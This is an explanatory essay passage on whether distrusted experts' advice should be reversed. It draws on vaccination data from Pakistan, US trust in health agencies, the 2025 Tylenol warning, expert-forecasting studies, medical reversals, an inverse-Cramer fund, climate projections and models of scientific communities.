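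| First dose | Share of children with a recorded dose | Change where Islamist support was one standard deviation higher | The same change among boys | Further change among girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42% | −5.8 points | −4.5 points | −2.8 points |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45% | −5.4 points | −3.9 points | −3.1 points |
| Measles | 28% | −5.4 points | −4.2 points | −2.4 points (could be chance) |

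Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th. Polio cases also rose. For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, a district had about 0.8 more cases a year, compared with an average of 0.9.

Vaccination seems to have fallen because of parents' decisions rather than a shortage of vaccinators. Administrative records show that districts with more Islamist support had as many vaccination drives as before. The Taliban's campaign of killing health workers began only in July 2012, after nearly all the children in the study were born, and the data did not include the tribal areas that suffered most. The number of violent incidents involving the Taliban did not explain the fall either, so fear of reprisals is a less likely cause than a change of mind.

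The figures depend on vaccination cards, though. When interviewers asked parents instead, only 3.6% said their child had not had the polio vaccine, and the share was even lower in the survey after the scandal. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann distrust these answers because parents tend to overstate vaccination. They also checked that parents in Islamist-leaning districts had not become less likely to own a card.

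Vaccination rates don't show whether parents ignored health workers or believed the opposite of what they said. Either way the child would usually go unvaccinated, because few parents would have an infant vaccinated if no health worker had ever suggested it. Rates in Islamist-leaning districts fell but stayed far above zero, so many parents there were still taking the advice.

The larger fall in vaccination among girls than among boys is more informative. It suggests that some parents were following a rival source, the Taliban, and believed its specific claim, since a recurring rumour held that the vaccines were meant to sterilise girls in particular. Parents who simply took a vaccinator's recommendation as a sign that vaccines were harmful would have had no reason to protect daughters more than sons.

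Data on where people got their news support the same conclusion. Vaccination fell most where many people did not rely on Pakistan's main newspapers and television channels, which covered the CIA scheme thoroughly. If news of the scheme alone had caused the fall, it should have been largest where people relied on those outlets. The fall was also larger in districts where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders. However, the data on news sources come from a 2013 survey of 7,648 people, and the scandal may already have changed whom they listened to.

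In districts with more Islamist support, parents also became less likely to consult a trained doctor about a sick child and more likely to consult a spiritualist, a homeopath or a chemist. The share of births with a traditional birth attendant rose by 3.8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in Islamist support.

Children born after mid-2012 were less affected. Around that time, vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying religious rulings that declared vaccines safe and permissible. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this as one possible reason for the recovery. If they are right, many parents wanted to hear the recommendation from someone they trusted, and had not taken the state's support for vaccines as evidence that they were dangerous.

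### Trust in American health agencies in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, distrust of federal health agencies used to be mainly Republican. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, his health secretary, many Democrats lost trust in the same agencies. KFF, a health policy research organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans whether they trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to give reliable information about vaccines:

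| When KFF asked | Democrats who trusted the CDC | Republicans who trusted the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 88% | About 40% |
| April 2025 | About 70% | 51% |
| September 2025 | 64% | About 40% |
| January 2026 | 55% | 43% |

The Democratic figures come from CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* and, for April 2025, from the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. Trust in the Food and Drug Administration, which approves vaccines, shifted in the same way between September 2023 and spring 2025, falling from 86% to 67% among Democrats and rising from 42% to 52% among Republicans (WYDaily, 2025).

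Republicans' new trust in the CDC did not last. KFF (2026) surveyed adults in January 2026, after a decision to recommend routine childhood vaccination against 11 diseases instead of 17. Only 44% were confident in federal health agencies' recommendations about childhood vaccines, and fewer than half of the people in each party trusted the agencies to make decisions based on science.

A fixed dislike of experts does not easily explain these swings. Democrats who trusted the CDC in 2023 but distrusted it in 2026 had seen its leaders and some of its advice change. They may have judged it by the same standard throughout, such as whether it agreed with paediatricians.

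Several surveys asked whom people would believe instead. In November 2025 the CDC had just changed what its website said about vaccines and autism. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* reports a survey of 1,006 adults that month, who said whose recommendation they would be more likely to accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, disagreed about a vaccine's safety:

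| Would be more likely to accept | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AMA's recommendation | 35% | 43% | 31% |
| The CDC's recommendation | 16% | 18% | 13% |
| Neither | 21% | 8% | 32% |

A further 27% of all adults were not sure. CIDRAP's *Poll shows Americans trust AMA over CDC when it comes to vaccines* gives the figures for the two bodies by party, and TechTarget reported the shares who would accept neither. Even Republicans, whose party ran the CDC, preferred the AMA by more than two to one.

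In an Axios/Ipsos poll in March 2026, 35% of respondents had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics than in the CDC, 8% had more confidence in the CDC, 23% had equal confidence in both, and 16% had confidence in neither, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*. An Annenberg survey the same month found that about three quarters of Americans trusted the main medical associations and about six in ten trusted the federal agencies, according to PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*.

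Most people who have lost faith in the CDC therefore seem to trust other experts. But these questions would not have identified anyone who believes the opposite of what the CDC says. If the AMA calls a vaccine safe and the CDC calls it unsafe, such a person would agree with the AMA and be counted among the 35%, along with people who trust doctors and have no view of the CDC.

The 21% who answered "neither" seem likely to ignore both bodies. On a question with two possible answers, anyone who believed the opposite of what one body said would have agreed with the other. Nearly a third of Republicans answered "neither". Some of them may already have had settled opinions about vaccines, or may prefer to ask their own doctor, who was not among the options.

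A better test would use a vaccine on which no medical association has taken a position. If distrustful Democrats who heard that Kennedy's CDC opposed the vaccine favored it more than those who had not heard the CDC's position, that would be evidence that people believe the opposite of what an authority they distrust says.

### Paracetamol after the White House warning

On 22 September 2025, Trump told pregnant women at a White House briefing to avoid Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol (acetaminophen), saying it would raise their babies' risk of autism. Doctors and scientists quickly replied that the evidence did not support this. So people who distrusted the administration heard the claim from a source they doubted and its denial from sources many of them trusted.

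The emergency physician Jeremy Faust and the health researcher Michael Barnett, in a research letter to *The Lancet*, compared the number of paracetamol orders in emergency departments up to 7 December with the number they predicted from earlier trends if there had been no White House briefing. They used records of 88,857 visits by pregnant patients aged 15 to 44 and 853,216 visits by women who were not pregnant, according to HealthDay's *Reduction in acetaminophen orders in ED after White House briefing*.

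*Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (KPBS, 2026) reports that emergency rooms' Tylenol orders for pregnant patients were 10% lower than predicted after the warning. Orders for comparable women who were not pregnant did not change, so a shortage or a seasonal change is unlikely to have caused the fall. The drop was 16% in the first month and reached 20% in the third week, according to Cobern (2026). *Tylenol use dropped among pregnant women after Trump administration autism claims* (eMarketer) notes that orders were returning to normal by December. Over the same period, doctors prescribed children far more leucovorin, which the briefing had promoted as an autism treatment, according to *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (Brown University, 2026).

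Behaviour therefore moved towards the administration's advice, although most Americans distrusted the people giving it. In the March 2026 poll, 70% of Americans had little or no trust in health information from Kennedy, and slightly more said the same of Trump (Axios, 2026). In a September 2025 KFF survey cited by eMarketer, only 4% thought it was definitely true that taking Tylenol in pregnancy raises the risk of autism, 35% thought it was definitely false, and about 30% each chose "probably true" and "probably false".

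The fall could have happened without any distrustful woman changing her behaviour. If pregnant patients held the same views as the public, about 34% of them thought the claim was at least probably true, and three in ten of those women going without the drug would account for the whole 10% drop. But some women who doubted the claim may also have avoided the drug as a precaution. A woman who thinks there is only a 10% chance that a painkiller harms her baby may still put up with a headache, much as Ruth voted against fluoride that she thought was probably safe.

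Doctors may have caused part of the fall by offering something else when they expected an argument. The records can't rule this out, because they show what doctors ordered and not what patients asked for. The data also leave out the tablets that women take at home, where no doctor can reassure them.

The study could hardly have detected women who took Trump's warning as a sign that paracetamol was safe. Such a woman would have kept taking it for pain as before. She would have changed the figures only if she had previously avoided it, and Americans had little reason to avoid such a familiar drug before the briefing. To find these women, researchers would have to ask them how safe they thought paracetamol was.

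## How accurate reversing the experts would be

On a yes-or-no question, someone who reverses an expert is right as often as the expert is wrong. If toxicologists are right 90% of the time, Ruth would be right 10% of the time by reversing them. So reversing beats guessing only if experts do worse than chance.

### Questions with more than two answers

Suppose an expert chooses one of five options and is right 10% of the time. Rejecting her choice leaves a 90% chance spread over the other four, or 22.5% each if Ruth has no reason to prefer one of them. She would be right 20% of the time by picking at random, so reversing this expert gains her only 2.5 points. With *k* options and an expert who is right with probability *p*, each of the remaining options has a probability of

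$$\frac{1-p}{k-1}$$

For an expert who is right 10% of the time, this gives:

| Number of options | Chance of being right by guessing | Chance that the expert's choice is right | Chance for each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | 10% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 4.7% |

This expert is wrong nine times in ten, which is no better than guessing if there are ten options. If there are twenty, she is right twice as often as someone guessing, so Ruth should still follow her advice.

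According to *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, we easily mistake an unreliable person for an anti-reliable one. Someone who knows nothing about Africa will almost never be able to name the capital of Burkina Faso, but will get about half of true-or-false questions about Africa right. We notice the failures on open questions and wrongly expect similar failures on true-or-false ones.

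Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, made a similar point in his 2007 essay "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence". According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, he argued that being stupid or evil doesn't make a person's beliefs false, since even Stalin believed that 2 + 2 = 4. A wiki entry also called *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* adds that you can't get the truth just by negating the conclusions of faulty reasoning.

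In a later version of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people who believe in flying saucers for bad reasons are evidence against aliens only if there would be fewer of them if aliens existed, for instance because the aliens suppressed flying-saucer cults. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* replies that learning about people's bad reasons can still be useful. If Ruth believes a claim partly because many people make it, and then learns that they would make it whether or not it was true, her confidence should fall, but only to what it was before she took their opinion into account.

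### How often experts do worse than chance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the best-known evidence of poor expert forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as an increase, a decrease or little change, and the experts gave a probability for each. Tetlock compared their forecasts with those of a "dart-throwing chimpanzee", a forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability.

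The experts' probabilities were further than the chimpanzee's from how often things actually happened. Outcomes they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and outcomes they called certain happened only about 75% of the time. But the experts were better than the chimpanzee at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, since an outcome they called certain was about five times as likely to happen as one they called impossible. Someone who reversed them and expected the "impossible" outcomes would have been wrong about 85% of the time.

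An overconfident expert can therefore score no better than a guesser and still be worth listening to. Suppose an expert is always certain of her answer to yes-or-no questions and is right three times in four. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it did not, so lower scores are better. Ruth's average score would depend on how she used the expert's answers:

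| What Ruth does | Probability she gives the expert's answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | 100% | 0.25 |
| Discounts | 75% | 0.19 |
| Ignores | 50% | 0.25 |
| Reverses | 0% | 0.75 |

Later studies have also found that some experts do little better than simple rules. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, asked teams of social scientists to forecast trends such as life satisfaction and political polarization. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of ordinary people, though teams with expertise in the subject did better. These results are a reason to discount social scientists' forecasts or use a simple model instead, but they do not suggest that the opposite of a forecast is likely to come true.

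On other questions experts clearly beat chance. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled projects in which researchers traded bets on whether 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The market prices pointed to the right result 73% of the time, so always betting against them would have been right 27% of the time.

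Most people who distrust experts would reverse them only on claims they find suspicious. This is a poor strategy unless their suspicions are very accurate. Suppose toxicologists are right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no claims, and Ruth suspects 6 of the 10 wrong claims and 18 of the 90 right ones. She is three times as likely to suspect a wrong claim as a right one, so her suspicions are informative. If she follows the toxicologists on everything, she is right 90 times. If she reverses the 24 claims she suspects, she corrects 6 mistakes but makes 18 new ones, and is right only 78 times. If she tosses a coin on those 24, she is right about 84 times. Reversing would be more accurate than following the toxicologists only if she were more than nine times as likely to suspect a wrong claim as a right one.

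### Medical practices that trials overturned

People who distrust doctors can point to many mistakes. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 "medical reversals", established practices that a randomised trial showed to be no better than an older or lesser standard of care. The review covered the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017.

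The 396 reversals came from 13% of the 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials of medical practices. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which could not count as reversals. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, about 24% produced a reversal.

The true share of established medical practices that don't work could be lower or higher than 24%, because researchers do not choose practices to test at random. They have more reason to run a trial when doctors already doubt a treatment. Suppose medicine has 1,000 established practices, of which 60 are useless. If researchers test half of the useless ones and a tenth of the rest, they run 30 trials of useless practices and 94 of useful ones. About 24% of the trials would then overturn a practice, although only 6% of practices are useless. Leading journals may also inflate the figure by preferring surprising results. But the true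 share could be higher than 24% if useless practices are hard to spot and seldom get a trial.

Reversing doctors' advice can be wrong even when the advice doesn't work, because a practice that does no good may not do the opposite of what doctors intended. One trial on the list gave thigh-length compression stockings to some stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots occurred in 10% of patients who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. A patient who doubted that the stockings prevented clots would have been right, but one who believed that they caused clots would have been wrong. The stockings did cause more side effects, which occurred in 5% of patients who wore them and 1% of those who did not.

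Some trials found the opposite of what was expected. In one, people on a weight-loss programme who used a wearable activity tracker lost 3.5 kg over two years, while those without one lost 5.9 kg. Someone who reversed the claim that trackers help people lose weight would have been right. Herrera-Perez and colleagues do not report how many of the 396 were like this, and someone would have needed to know in advance which advice to reverse.

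### A fund that bet against a stock picker

Jim Cramer, a former hedge-fund manager who hosts the CNBC show *Mad Money*, has a reputation for bad stock tips. In March 2023, Tuttle Capital Management launched one fund that bet against his recommendations and another that bought what he recommended.

The fund that bet against Jim Cramer lost 15% and stopped trading on 13 February 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Second ETF inspired by Jim Cramer closing* (2024). It had attracted only $2.4 million. Over the same period the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 25%, according to *Inverse Jim Cramer ETF Shuttered* (2024). A fund that combined bets on rising and falling shares gained 19%. The portfolio manager, Matthew Tuttle, said the fund closed because of a lack of time and weak interest from investors. He also said it had served its purpose of showing the danger of following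 television stock pickers.

The sister fund closed first, in September 2023. Shortly before then, it had gained 2.2% according to Fortune (2023), or about 3.7% according to *Long Jim Cramer ETF Closes After $1.3M in Inflows* (Brewster, 2023). Fortune reported that the fund betting against Cramer had lost about 4.4% by then. So following him had beaten betting against him, but neither fund had done well.

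People who bet against a bad stock picker can easily lose money. Suppose the market rises by 25% and his picks rise by 20%. He has done worse than someone choosing shares at random would on average, but a person who only bets against his picks loses 20%. To profit from his poor judgement, she would also have to put the same amount into the whole market. The two bets together would earn 5% before costs.

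The fund is weak evidence about the quality of Cramer's tips, because it ran for less than a year and its managers chose which of his tips to bet against and when to stop. If his tips were reliably bad, other traders would also have a reason to bet against them, and prices would adjust until there was little left to gain.

### Climate projections and sceptics' forecasts

Climate scientists have published numerical predictions for decades, so we can check how accurate reversing them would have been. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred. The projections also depended on assumptions about future carbon dioxide emissions, which climate models do not predict. After the researchers adjusted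 for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

Some of the inaccurate projections were too warm and some too cool, but all the projections were of warming, and the planet warmed. Someone who reversed them and expected cooling would have been wrong every time, while someone who expected somewhat less warming than projected would have been closer to the truth when the models ran too warm.

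Some sceptics forecast cooling. In 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, bet the climate scientist James Annan $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be cooler on average than 1998–2003, but it was warmer. In 2011 John McLean, an Australian sceptic, predicted that the year would probably be the coolest since 1956 or earlier, but it was among the dozen warmest since 1880. These are two conspicuous failures, so, like the list of overturned medical practices, they do not give an error rate. Many other sceptics expected mild warming or made no numerical forecast, so a fair comparison is difficult.

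### When the less popular answer is right

On some questions most people are wrong, and researchers can identify those questions without already knowing the answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to give their own answer and to predict what share of others will give each answer. The researchers then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

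One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is not (Harrisburg is), but many people think so because Philadelphia is large and famous. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes. Suppose also that everyone knows that about 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and about 65% if it were only a famous city. Nobody is sure which is the case, so everyone predicts a share between 65% and 90%. If people thought the two cases equally likely before considering what they had heard about Philadelphia, Bayes' rule gives these predictions:

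| | Share of people | Share they expect to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 65% | 80% |
| People who say no | 35% | 71% |
| Everyone, on average | | 76% |

On average, people expect 24% to say no, but 35% do, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method chooses it. If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90% would have said yes, which is more than anyone predicted, so the method would have chosen "yes".

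Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and artwork prices. It made about 21% fewer errors than choosing the majority answer.

The method sometimes goes against the majority of experts, but it does not treat any individual expert as an anti-expert. In the example, each yes is still slight evidence that Philadelphia is the capital, because people are more likely to say yes if it is. A 65% majority is evidence against it only because yes would have won by more if Philadelphia were the capital, just as a lukewarm recommendation letter is evidence against a candidate.

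Someone who merely distrusts experts cannot apply this method, because they also need to know what experts expected their colleagues to say. If 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, the minority answer would be surprisingly popular only if the scientists had expected more than 97% to agree.

### Experts whose estimates deserve a negative weight

When two experts tend to make the same mistakes, the best way to combine their estimates can be to move away from one of them. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, gave the standard formula. Suppose the typical size (standard deviation) of the errors is *σ*<sub>A</sub> for expert A and *σ*<sub>B</sub> for expert B, neither is too high or too low on average, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The weight on B that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

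$$w_B = \frac{\sigma_A^2 - r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

and A gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*<sub>B</sub>. If B is the less accurate expert, his weight is negative when *r* is greater than *σ*<sub>A</sub>/*σ*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose two toxicologists estimate the safe daily dose of a preservative. Alice's errors are typically 10 mg and Bob's 20 mg, and the correlation between them is 0.8, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty study. The formula gives Bob a weight of −1/3 and Alice 4/3. If Alice says 50 mg and Bob says 62 mg, the best estimate is 46 mg, lower than either of theirs. When the faulty study makes Alice's estimate too high, it usually makes Bob's even higher, so Bob's higher estimate is a sign that both are too high.

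Using Bob's estimate this way reduces the typical error from 10 mg to about 9 mg. But if the correlation is really 0.3, the same weights increase it to 13 mg, and Ruth would do better using Alice's estimate alone. She would need a long record of both toxicologists' mistakes to know which case she was in.

Bob is not an anti-expert either. If Ruth heard only from him, a higher estimate from him should raise hers. She moves away from what he says only because she already has a better estimate from Alice.

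### Simulated scientists who reverse one another

Reversing can also affect a whole community, because people learn from one another. O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 scientists who, like Jill with Ian, lose confidence in a colleague's report as their beliefs grow further apart. They compared communities where scientists ignored colleagues whose beliefs were far from their own with communities where scientists reversed those colleagues' reports.

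The scientists choose between two options, which we can think of as treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows this. Treatment B works more often, but the scientists know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than A. In each round, they use the treatment they currently think is better and honestly report the results to everyone. Everyone learns only from the results of B, since they already know how often A works.

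Jill then changes her belief by a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence. If *c* is her confidence that a reported result really occurred, her new belief that B is better is

$$c\times P(\text{B better}\mid\text{result}) + (1-c)\times P(\text{B better}\mid\text{no such result})$$

Suppose B works 80% of the time if it is better and 20% of the time if it is worse. Jill is 30% confident that B is better, Ian is 90% confident, and the trust multiplier *m* is 2. Ian reports that B worked on a patient. If Jill were certain that B had worked, her belief that it is better would rise to 63%. If she were certain that B had failed, her belief would fall to 10%. But their beliefs are so far apart that she thinks there is only a 26% chance that B worked, compared with 38% before he spoke. By Jeffrey's rule, her belief falls from 30% to 23%. If she ignored Ian, it would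 stay at 30%.

Reversing Ian also makes it harder for more moderate colleagues to persuade Jill. Suppose Kate, who is 55% confident in B, then reports a success too. Jill partly trusts Kate because their beliefs are closer. Kate's report would raise Jill's belief in B from 30% to 47% if she had ignored Ian, but only from 23% to 35% if she had reversed him. Ian's belief in B also grows with each success he sees, so Jill distrusts him more each time. If he reported a second success straight after the first, her belief would fall from 23% to 8%.

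Communities split slightly more often when their members reversed distant colleagues than when they ignored them, and more scientists ended up falsely believing that A was better. Scientists on the wrong side who ignored distant colleagues kept varying degrees of doubt about B. Among those who reversed them, confidence in B fell below 1%, which left them almost impossible to persuade. Reversing did slightly better on average in a few settings, mostly in small communities, where chance has more influence.

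Reversing the experts does badly in this model because every report is honest and the evidence comes from the scientists who favour the better treatment. The doubters therefore have the most to learn from the people they distrust most.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) extended the model to scientists who judge one another by their beliefs on two unrelated questions. Suppose Jill and Kate agree exactly about genetically modified crops, but Jill is certain that vaccines are safe and Kate is certain that they are not. The distance between their beliefs is then 1, so if *m* is 1.5, each will reverse the other's honest data about crops because they disagree about vaccines. In simulations where half the community began certain of one answer to the first question and half of the other, the scientists tended to split on the second question along the same lines.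 As distrust increased, fewer of them reached the truth about the second question, whether they reversed or ignored data from colleagues whose beliefs were far from their own.

Distrust can help if some scientists are dishonest. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies set up in 1954, supposedly to study the health effects of smoking, and which selectively shared misleading results. They also describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which one scientist tests only the worse treatment and reports inflated success rates. The other scientists do better when they can discount or ignore that scientist's data, but they don't treat it as evidence for the opposite conclusion.
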